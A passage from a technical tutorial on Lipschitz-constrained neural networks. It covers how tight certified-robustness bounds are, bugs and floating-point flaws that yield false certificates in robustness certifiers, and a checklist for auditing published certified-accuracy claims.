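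The training radius is usually larger than the test radius, because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. For LipNeXt on ImageNet, the maximum training radius is 1.5 times the test radius. For a test radius of 108/255, this rule would give a training radius of 162/255 and a target margin of 0.898. An image that just reaches this target could lose a third of its margin and still meet the threshold for 108/255. In the worked example, the hinge would then also penalize the image with a margin of 0.8.

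LiResNet's training radius starts at a tenth of the test radius, rises steadily to twice the test radius by the halfway point of training, and then stays there. For a test radius of 36/255, it rises from 3.6/255 to 72/255. Starting with a small radius lets the network learn to classify before the loss requires wide margins.

If one network will be certified at several radii, the largest should guide the choice of training radius. Hu, Leino and colleagues raised LiResNet's maximum training radius from 72/255 to 108/255 because they also wanted to report CRA at 108/255. The new maximum is three times the smallest radius they tested but does not exceed the largest.

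If a network has high clean accuracy but certified radii near zero, the loss requires too small a margin. The first remedy is to increase the offset or the training radius. If the offset already matches the target, t may be too low, which concentrates the loss on the hardest images.

If clean accuracy collapses on both the training and test images, the training radius or t is probably too high, or α in the HKR loss is too low. It helps to lower the target, raise it more gradually or use weaker data augmentation. If CRA is high on the training images but much lower on the test images, the network is overfitting, and more training data helps more than a wider margin.

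If results change suddenly after an edit to the data pipeline, the offset and temperature may no longer match the scale of the inputs. Both are in the same units as the scores, which are the units of input distance when the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. Standardizing the pixels can multiply distances by 4, and the offset and temperature must then grow by the same factor to have the same effect.

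## Measuring how loose the layerwise bound is

Training can widen the margins, but the certified radius also depends on the Lipschitz bound they are divided by. A bound ten times too high gives a tenth of the radius that the exact Lipschitz constant would give. Even the radius from the exact constant can fall well short of the true distance to the decision boundary, so it helps to separate that gap from the one caused by a loose bound.

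Take a two-class network with a single score f. At some image the score is m, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is at distance d. Let U be the layerwise product bound, K the true Lipschitz constant, and K_x the Lipschitz constant within distance d of the image. The certified radius is m/U, and the true distance exceeds it by the factor

d / (m/U) = (U/K) · (K/K_x) · (K_x · d/m)

None of the three terms on the right can be below 1:

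- U/K, the estimation gap, compares the product bound with the true constant.
- K/K_x, the location gap, compares the steepest slope anywhere with the steepest slope near this image.
- K_x · d/m, the path gap, compares the steepest slope near the image with the average slope on the way to the boundary.

For example, let m = 0.4, U = 2, K = 1.6, K_x = 1 and d = 0.6. The certified radius is 0.2, a third of the true distance, and the three gaps are 1.25, 1.6 and 1.5. With more classes, the same formula applies to the score difference for each rival class.

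### How the product overshoots

Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has norm 1, so the product bound is 1. But together they multiply both inputs by 0.1, so the true constant is 0.1 and the estimation gap is 10.

Activations can widen the gap. The ReLU network for |x| from the section on activations has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1, because its two hidden units are never active together. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows that, in general, the product bound is exact only if each activation layer turns the direction that one layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can only keep entries or set them to zero, so it can align the two directions only partly. For random directions in high dimensions, the best possible alignment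 is 1/π. If one singular value dominates in every layer, the product bound is too high by a factor of about π per activation layer, or about π⁴ ≈ 97 for five linear layers with four activation layers between them.

They also measured the gap on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, small enough for a search over a fine grid to approximate the true constant closely.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid | Product bound / slope |
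|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

SeqLip is a tighter bound that splits each weight matrix between its two neighboring activation layers and finds the worst activation pattern for each layer separately. On AlexNet it gives 5.5 million, compared with 36 million for the product bound. The 5.5 million is an approximation rather than a proven bound, because it was computed from only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, using a heuristic search for the worst patterns.

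In untrained networks, the product bound can grow with depth far faster than the true Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with random weights at the usual initialization scale. If the network is wide enough and has no biases, its true constant grows with the number of hidden layers L as √(1 + ln L), up to a constant factor. Going from 1 hidden layer to 50 multiplies this expression by 2.2. The product bound grows by a factor of about 10²² over the same range, because each additional weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83. Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't give the gap for a trained network.

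### What a small product bound rules out

Huster and colleagues proved that some functions with a small Lipschitz constant have a large product bound in every ReLU network that computes them. Their theorem is stated for the maximum norm and concerns the slope of the network's output along a straight line through the input space. They define the slope's intrinsic variability as the sum of its absolute changes plus its absolute values at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4.

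If the product of the layers' norms is at most k, the intrinsic variability along any line is at most 2k. The proof follows it through the network:

1. Moving along the line at speed 1 in the maximum norm changes each input at a constant rate of at most 1. A constant slope w has intrinsic variability 2|w|, so each input starts with at most 2.
2. A linear layer adds up its inputs with weights. The intrinsic variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the parts' variabilities times the absolute weights, so it grows at most by the largest absolute row sum, which is the layer's norm.
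3. ReLU never increases it. For the line x, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 before ReLU. Afterwards the slope changes once by 1 and is 0 and 1 at the ends, which again gives 2.

Computing |x| therefore requires a product bound of at least 2. A zigzag with n corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has intrinsic variability 2n + 2, so it requires a product bound of at least n + 1. Every ReLU network that computes such a zigzag with nine corners has an estimation gap of at least 10. No finite product bound is enough to approximate a sine wave arbitrarily well along the whole real line.

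The same argument works in the Euclidean norm for networks with one hidden layer. It doesn't extend directly to deeper networks because step 2 ignores the signs of the weights, which can increase a matrix's spectral norm.

Huster and colleagues looked for this limit by training a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits. They penalized the product of its two layers' norms, using the maximum norm in some runs and the Euclidean norm in others. The penalty enlarged the certified region, but as they strengthened it, clean accuracy fell and the region eventually stopped growing, on both training and test images. Adding layers helped only slightly with the Euclidean penalty, and deeper networks were hard to train with the maximum-norm penalty. The certificates were also far weaker than the distances between different digits would allow. Since more units and longer training hardly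 improved the certificates on the training images, they attributed the weak results to underfitting and called for more powerful models. MaxMin, which came later, removes the obstacle in their simplest example, because a MaxMin network can compute |x| with a product bound of 1.

They also tested a bound that treats two layers together. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is linear for a fixed set of active hidden units, and its matrix is W₂ · diag(s) · W₁, where s is 1 for each active unit and 0 for the rest. The paired-layer bound is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns s. It is exactly 1 for the network that computes |x|. On the digits, penalizing a computable version of this bound gave better certificates than penalizing the product of the layer norms.

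The paired-layer bound can still be too high because it includes activation patterns that no input produces. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 on either side, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two units are never active together, but the bound includes the case where both are active and gives 2.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

With n hidden units there are 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰ for 500 units. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, by showing that a method for computing it would also solve a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube. Unless P equals NP, any method that runs in polynomial time on every network can only estimate the constant for some of them.

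### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which treats all layers together. Take two inputs that differ by δ. Let uᵢ be the resulting difference at hidden unit i before ReLU and sᵢ the difference after it. Since sᵢ always lies between 0 and uᵢ, the product sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP searches for nonnegative weights λᵢ and the smallest γ for which

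γ‖δ‖² − ‖change in output‖² − 2 · Σ λᵢsᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of δ and s. The sum is never negative, so the squared change in output is at most γ‖δ‖², and √γ is a valid Lipschitz bound. The condition requires that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem with reliable solvers.

For |x|, the two hidden differences are δ and −δ, and the output changes by s₁ + s₂. With γ and both weights equal to 1, the left-hand side is (δ − s₁ + s₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant of 1. On networks trained on the digits, its bounds were almost equal to the true constant.

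An early variant replaced the separate weights λᵢ with a full matrix, but published counterexamples show that this variant is invalid. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) cite them in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* and keep the matrix diagonal.

LipSDP is hard to scale because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. A single convolution with 32 output channels, applied to a CIFAR image at full resolution, has 32,768 units. With the 3,072 inputs, the matrix has 1.3 billion entries. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that each layer interacts only with its neighbors to split the large constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. This saves the most time on deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds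 for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP remain much less scalable than the product bound.

Ul Abdeen and colleagues report that training an 18-layer network on ImageNet with LipDiff, a version of LipSDP adapted to gradient-based training, took 8.2 hours and used 117 GB of memory. GloRo, which uses the product bound, took 36 minutes and used 5.3 GB.

Their own method, RS-LMI, needed about as little computation as GloRo but does not give a tighter estimate. It handles each layer separately, which by their own theorem gives the product of the spectral norms. To save more time, it checks each layer's norm only on a random subspace, which can miss the direction the layer stretches most. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. On a random 50-dimensional subspace, the largest stretch is typically only about 2.4. The smaller bounds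 they report come from differently trained networks, so they don't show that RS-LMI estimates a given network's constant more accurately.

### LipLT: a cheaper improvement

Fazlyab and colleagues found a compromise called LipLT. It rewrites ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The first part is linear, so it merges with the neighboring weight matrices, and the second has Lipschitz constant ½. For two layers this gives

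L ≤ ½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

The first term uses the norm of the combined matrix, which accounts for misalignment between the layers. For three layers, the bound is the average of four products:

¼ · ( ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖ )

LipLT averages over all ways of grouping adjacent layers. The ordinary product bound is the largest term in this average, so LipLT never exceeds it and can improve on it by a factor of at most 2 per activation layer. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can compute many of them in parallel.

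The table compares the estimators on the small examples, with a ReLU between the two diagonal layers.

| Function | True constant | Product bound | LipLT | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagonal layers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| \|x\| | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three estimators fail on the last function because they ignore the biases. With biases of +1 instead of −1, both units would be active between −1 and 1, and the slope there really would be 2.

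Fazlyab and colleagues also compared LipLT with the product bound on trained image classifiers. Each figure in this comparison is √2 times the bound for the whole score vector, and the basic certificate divides the margin by that figure.

| Data | Product bound | LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 23.4 | 6.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 |

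Applying LipLT directly to each score difference lowered the averages further, to 64.1, 11.3 and 9.5. For the digit network, the product bound certified barely 1% of the images at radius 1.58, while LipLT gave a CRA of 63.4%. But the training loss contained the LipLT bound, so nothing kept the product bound low. The ratios would probably be smaller for networks trained with the product bound instead.

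### Training a network to fit its bound

Most work on Lipschitz-constrained networks keeps the product bound, which is easy to compute, and changes the network until the bound is nearly tight. Orthogonal layers are one way to do this. If every hidden layer is square and orthogonal and the activation is MaxMin, the Jacobian up to the last layer is an orthogonal matrix at almost every input. At those inputs, the gradient of a score difference always has the same length, which is the distance between the two classes' rows in the last layer. The estimation gap and the location gap for that score difference are therefore both exactly 1. Practical networks also have layers that reduce the number of dimensions, but the digit classifiers with a limit of 10 mentioned earlier still came close to their bound.

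GloRo achieves a similar result through its loss, because unnecessary steepness makes predictions fail the certification test. Leino and colleagues compared the product bounds of their trained networks with the steepest slopes they could find.

| Data | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Steepest slope found near an image, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
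| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

A search can miss the steepest point, so the true constants are at least as large as the slopes in the last two columns. The estimation gap is therefore at most 1.2 for the digits, 1.4 for CIFAR-10 and 2.1 for Tiny ImageNet, below the gaps of 5 to 1,126 in Scaman and Virmaux's networks. The estimation and location gaps together are at most 2.9, 4.3 and 16 relative to the average constant near an image.

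Training affects CRA more than the choice of estimator does here. Leino and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps toward a wrong answer. Changes of up to 36/255 reduced its accuracy from 85.7% to 31.9%, so even a perfect certificate could not give it a CRA above 31.9%. GloRo reached a CRA of 58.4% with the simple product bound.

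Even if the bound is tight after training, the constraint may still have harmed the network. Huster and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with a small product bound cannot compute functions whose slope changes a lot. Training may therefore tighten the bound by making the function simpler than the task requires.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The difference between CRA and accuracy under attack also indicates how loose the bound is. The table gives all figures as percentages of test images. "Undecided" images survive the attack but have no certificate at that radius. The LipLT networks were trained with the method of Fazlyab and colleagues.

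| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Under attack | CRA | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, digits | 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 2.1 |
| GloRo, digits | 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 19.1 |
| GloRo, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 10.8 |
| GloRo, Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 9.9 |
| LipLT, digits | 1.58 | 96.27 | 88.04 | 63.37 | 24.67 |
| LipLT, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 | 8.15 |
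| LipLT, Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 23.97 | 23.04 | 17.98 | 5.06 |

An undecided image may be safe, or a stronger attack might succeed on it. The share of undecided images depends heavily on the radius, as the two rows for GloRo on the digits show. On CIFAR-10, an exact global constant would enlarge GloRo's certified radii by at most 44%. If any safe images remained uncertified after that, the location and path gaps would be the cause.

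### Local bounds

Near a given image, many ReLU units may stay on or stay off for every permitted change. One can delete the units that stay off before computing the norms. In the network for |x|, suppose the input is 3 and may change by less than 1. The second unit, ReLU(−x), stays at zero, so only the first unit remains, with its two weights of 1. The product bound falls from 2 to 1, which is the exact slope.

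Local bounds have to be calculated separately for every image, which takes more time and memory. Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with BCP, an earlier training method that uses local bounds. BCP took 5.8 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test images, while GloRo took 0.4 seconds. BCP also used about ten times as much memory per image, and an epoch of training took 47.5 seconds, compared with 6.9 for GloRo.

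Huang and colleagues developed a more efficient local method in 2021. It uses a version of ReLU with an upper cutoff, so a unit's output is also constant when its input is large. In a comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues, this method reached a CRA of 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and 20.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Adding MaxMin raised these figures to 60.7% and 23.4%, compared with 58.4% and 22.4% for GloRo, which also uses MaxMin. On CIFAR-10, the change of activation added 6.4 points, but the lead over GloRo was only 2.3 points. The global LipLT bound reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 18.0% on Tiny ImageNet, so local bounds have no clear advantage once training keeps the global constant low.

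### When the certificate equals the true distance

The signed distance function of a decision boundary gives the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If a network's score is this function and its product bound is 1, all three gaps equal 1. Brau and colleagues call such networks signed distance classifiers and note that the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial change.

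A slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, suppose a network with a product bound of 1 computes f(x) = 1 − | |x| − 0.5 |. At x = 0 the score is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. But as x moves away from 0 in either direction, the score rises to 1 before falling, and it reaches 0 only at a distance of 1.5. The estimation and location gaps are 1, and the path gap is 3. Orthogonal layers with folding activations can produce functions like this, so they don't guarantee exact certificates.

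The score matches the distance to the boundary more closely when the input is near it. Brau and colleagues cite the result that if a smooth function's gradient has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, then near the boundary the function equals the signed distance to it. In the example, the input x = 1 has score 0.5 and is 0.5 from the boundary.

### Measuring the gaps on a trained network

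To find out where a network loses certified radius, choose a sample of correctly classified test images and proceed as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound U for the score difference between each pair of classes, using norms that are never too low.
2. Search for the steepest slope of each score difference over the whole input range. Luo and colleagues maximize the length of the gradient by gradient ascent, which works for smooth activations. For ReLU and MaxMin the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so this search cannot make progress. Instead, move two inputs x and x′ to maximize the difference between their values divided by ‖x − x′‖, and repeat from many starting pairs. The best result is a lower bound on K.
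3. Attack each image with a method that looks for the nearest misclassified input, and record its distance D and the class it reaches.
4. Repeat the slope search within distance D of the image, for the score difference between the true class and the class that the attack reached. This estimates K_x.
5. Divide D by the certified radius to get the total looseness, and use the formula at the start of this section, with D in place of d, to split it into the three gaps. If a different rival sets the certified radius, an extra factor remains.

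If the attack misses the nearest boundary point, D is too large and the certificate looks looser than it is. Similarly, the estimation gap looks too large if the slope search misses the steepest region. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the grid search found a slope of 17.1, but the steepest slope at any training point was 10.04, and another search method found only 5.77. The best approach is therefore to run several methods and keep the highest slope and the shortest attack distance.

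If the estimation gap dominates, LipLT or more nearly orthogonal layers should help. If the location gap is large, local bounds are a better choice, and if the path gap is large, the better choice is a verifier that follows the function from piece to piece. If D is small for most images, no estimator can enlarge the certificates much, and the network needs to be trained for wider margins. If the search finds a slope above U, or the attack succeeds within the certified radius, the certificate is invalid.

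## Checking that the certificate is valid in real code

The certificate theorem is about functions on the real numbers, but a certifier is a program that estimates the Lipschitz constant, computes the scores with rounded arithmetic and compares the margin with a threshold. An error in any of these steps can produce a false certificate, meaning that some input within the certified radius gets a different prediction.

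### Constants that are too small

An underestimated Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large, and power iteration underestimates the constant until it converges. If it stops 1% short in each of 30 layers, the product of the estimates is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 times the true product, and the radii come out 35% too large. A claimed radius of 36/255 should then be only 26.6/255.

Running power iteration for more rounds reduces the error, but the estimate never becomes an upper bound on the layer's norm. Gram iteration does give an upper bound. Power iteration is still useful for finding mistakes, because each estimate is the factor by which the layer stretches some vector. If an estimate exceeds the claimed norm by more than rounding error could explain, the claim is wrong.

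This test has to use the layer exactly as it runs, with the same padding and stride, so that it can also catch a norm computed from a flattened kernel, or a formula for circular padding applied to a layer that pads differently.

A layer described as orthogonal may be only approximately so at test time. Parseval training never reaches exact orthogonality, and a truncated series can make the layer stretch or shrink its inputs, depending on where the series stops. For a rotation by a small angle θ, the matrix exponential truncated after the squared term multiplies lengths by √(1 + θ⁴/4), which is above 1. Adding the cubic term makes the factor slightly smaller than 1, which does not invalidate the certificate.

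A quick check on a weight matrix W is to compute the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I from the final weights. If this norm is e, no singular value of W exceeds √(1 + e). With e = 0.01 in each of 30 layers, the product of the layers' spectral norms is below 1.17, so dividing the certified radii by 1.17 makes them valid again.

### Radii in the wrong units

If the certification code doesn't account for dividing the pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25, a reported radius of 108/255 is only 27/255 in pixel units, below the smallest of the usual benchmark radii.

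It is easy to forget to adjust the radius for division by the standard deviation, because the division often happens in the code that loads the data, not in the network. A test for this mistake is to change one pixel of an image by a known amount and measure the distance between the two versions as they enter the first layer. Multiplying the radius by the standard deviation, or by the smallest one if the color channels have different values, corrects the mistake.

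### Errors in the GloRo code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray describe three ways they found to get false certificates from the reference implementation of GloRo.

The first was a bug in power iteration. In each round, the code rescaled a vector by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which was added to avoid division by zero. In a layer with tiny weights, the vector can be shorter than 10⁻⁹. The rescaled vector is then much shorter than the intended length of 1, and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

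To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the computed constant became very small. At a radius of 1.58, the code computed a CRA of 98.42%. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. That is 86.8% of the 10,000 test images, although Brau and colleagues write in their tutorial that the share was greater than 98.42%.

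The reported figures were suspicious even without an attack, because a CRA only 0.03 points below clean accuracy is implausible at a radius almost half the smallest distance between two different digits. A network that Leino and colleagues trained with GloRo for this radius had a CRA of 62.8%.

The second bug was in how the code handled ties. To compute the "abstain" output, the code should exclude only the top class, but it excluded every class whose score equaled the top score. If all scores were equal, no classes remained for comparison, and the code certified the prediction at every radius, even though an input with tied top scores lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for such an input. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on networks that classify digits, clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 images.

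The third problem came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a limited number of digits. In float32, the common 32-bit format, extremely small products round to zero, so for a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed Lipschitz constants of 0 and certified every output at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that automatically checks each routine against the guarantees the programmer states for it. The main guarantee is that if the program certifies an input's score vector at a radius ε, every other input within ε of that input gets the same prediction.

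The program bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration to get the pairwise constants described earlier. It computes with exact fractions. Repeated squaring would make these fractions extremely long, so the program cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every round and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, so every new guess is an upper bound on √x. The proof assumes a few standard facts, for example that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

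On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 (36/255), its CRA was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than the GloRo code's. The bugs therefore hardly affect networks that nobody has tampered with, and using the proven program lowers certified accuracy very little. But the program is slow, taking 19 hours to compute the norms for the CIFAR-10 network.

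The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

### Rounding inside the network

Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the slack in a Lipschitz certificate does not always cover rounding error. This slack exists because the certificate uses an upper bound on the network's slope. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* puts the rounding error of Lipschitz networks at around 10⁻⁸ in float32, which seems negligible next to typical margins. However, a network in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed step no matter how close two inputs are.

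Murray looked for false certificates from the Dafny program on its three image classifiers. The search first uses a standard attack to cross the decision boundary, then closes in on the boundary until it finds a certified point with a neighbor that the network classifies differently. Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each network in each number format.

| Format | Significant bits | Radii of the false certificates |
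|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The radii in float16 are thousands of times larger than in float32. The largest, 0.009, equals a change of more than two steps in one color value. In float32, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. But those certificates held only because the rounding errors were small, and the certifier never checks that they are.

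Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and chose output biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic the scores hardly change, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighboring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors obscure small differences between scores.

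The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. With biases of three and four million, Murray found 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

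### A condition that includes rounding

Using a larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem, because the rounding error does not shrink as two inputs get closer. Murray instead subtracts a bound on the error from the margin. For each rival class, the condition is

computed margin at x − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference in exact arithmetic. E_x bounds the rounding error of the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof has three steps:

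1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E_x.
2. The exact margin at any other input within ε is lower by at most L·ε.
3. The computed margin at that other input is lower than its exact margin by at most E_ball.

In the earlier example, the margin was 0.4 and L was √2. At radius 72/255, L·ε is 0.3993, so the certificate fails if the two error bounds add up to more than 0.0007.

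To find the error bounds, Murray follows the rounding error from layer to layer. Let D bound the error that enters a layer, and let r bound the length of the layer's input. Leaving out biases and some very small terms, the error that comes out is at most about

‖W‖ · D + n · u · ‖ |W| ‖ · r

where n is the number of inputs to the layer, u is the format's largest relative rounding error, and |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The first term passes on the existing error and the second adds new error. The method also checks that no number in the layer can exceed the largest value the format can hold, because the error formula fails after such an overflow.

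In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs, n·u is 0.0002 in float32 but 1.5 in float16. Murray's certifier rejects any network with a layer where n·u is 1 or more. In float16 it certified nothing on any of the networks tested.

The table lists CRA in percent to show how much the condition lowers it in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst case. HIGGS is a tabular dataset of particle-physics measurements, and its radius of 0.1 is in units of each measurement's standard deviation.

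| Data | Rounding ignored | Worst-case error | Partly measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |

The rounding error grows with the norm of the input, so it matters most when that norm is large compared with the certified radius. The ratio of the norm to the radius is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the handwritten characters. The network for the handwritten characters loses much less CRA, even though its hidden layers are the same sizes as those of the CIFAR-10 network.

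Murray's condition rejected every known counterexample, and it certified none of the test images on the networks with huge biases. In float64 it removed no certificates. Murray also ran Gram iteration in float64 with a bound on its rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms to 19.5 seconds.

A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it. The theory assumes standard rounding, but Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 results with zero. Slightly larger error terms account for this. The theory does not cover specialized GPU routines that round in other ways.

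### What low-precision training implies

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits. Training was stable, whereas LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format and had to stay in float32. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. But a certificate depends only on the final weights and on how the network runs at prediction time, both of which can be checked after training.

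Low precision affects the weights first. If rounding errors behave like random noise, storing a large orthogonal matrix in bfloat16 raises its largest singular value to about 1.0022. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies two such matrices per block, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.15 instead of 1.

Rounding the scores can also create a false certificate. Scores of 2.087 and 1.691 have a margin of 0.396, which is just too small to certify a radius of 72/255 when the Lipschitz constant is 1. In bfloat16 the scores become 2.094 and 1.688, and the margin of 0.406 is large enough.

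Under Murray's rule, 256 inputs are already too many for a bfloat16 layer, and LipNeXt's layers have between 1,024 and 8,192. This worst-case limit assumes that the sums are also computed in bfloat16. GPUs usually add the products in float32, which is far more accurate, but Murray leaves that case to future work. Hu and colleagues do not state which precision they used for certification, so their CRA figures are not guarantees for a network that runs in bfloat16.

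It is safer to use bfloat16 only for training, then convert the weights to float32, orthogonalize them again and bound their norms in float64. The network should run in float32 both when CRA is measured and in deployment.

### Auditing a published claim

1. Find the norm and the units of the radius. Trace an image from the file to the first layer, and convert the radius to pixel units.
2. Check the formula. In the Euclidean norm, the margin must exceed √2·L·ε, or the pairwise constant times ε for every rival class.
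3. List every operation that runs at prediction time, including pooling, padding and residual sums, and give each one a constant.
4. Recompute the norms from the final weights with a method that never underestimates, for the layers as they actually run.
5. Run power iteration on the same layers with many rounds and several random starts. Any result clearly above the claimed norm disproves it.
6. Halve the weights of one ReLU layer, including any biases, and double the weights of the next. The network's bound should not change.
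7. Give the certifier a score vector with a tie for first place. It must refuse to certify it at any radius.
8. Attack certified images within their radius, starting with those that barely passed. Confirm each success by recomputing the distance in higher precision.
9. Compare CRA with accuracy under attack at the same radius. A higher CRA proves an error, and a CRA almost equal to clean accuracy at a large radius is a reason to look for one.
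10. Find out which number format produced the scores and which one the deployed network uses. Compute the scores again in float64, and distrust any certificate whose spare margin is not much larger than the difference.

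## Which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A certificate is exact only if the network's scores follow the distance to the decision boundary. That distance is a 1-Lipschitz function, so an architecture should be able to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. A family of 1-Lipschitz networks is universal if, for every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region and every error ε above zero, some network in the family stays within ε of the function throughout the region. Whether a family is universal depends on its activation, the norm that limits its weights and the number of outputs.

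### Why the classical theorem does not settle the question

According to the classical universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the weights, and Anil and colleagues point out that the usual constructions have large Lipschitz constants. For example, 100 sigmoid units can approximate f(x) = x between 0 and 1 with a staircase. Each unit adds a step of height 0.01, and an input weight of 10,000 makes the steps sharp. The error is at most about 0.005, but the slope in the middle of each step is 25 and the layerwise product bound is 2,500.

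Neumayer and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if the only constraint is that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They add that this has little practical value, because computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard. Limiting every layer gives a known bound for the whole network, but it also restricts which functions the network can represent. We saw earlier that a ReLU network limited in this way must be linear if its slope is 1 almost everywhere. Neumayer and colleagues go further and show that it can have slope 1 on at most one of its linear pieces, so it cannot represent |x|, which needs two.

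### The lattice argument

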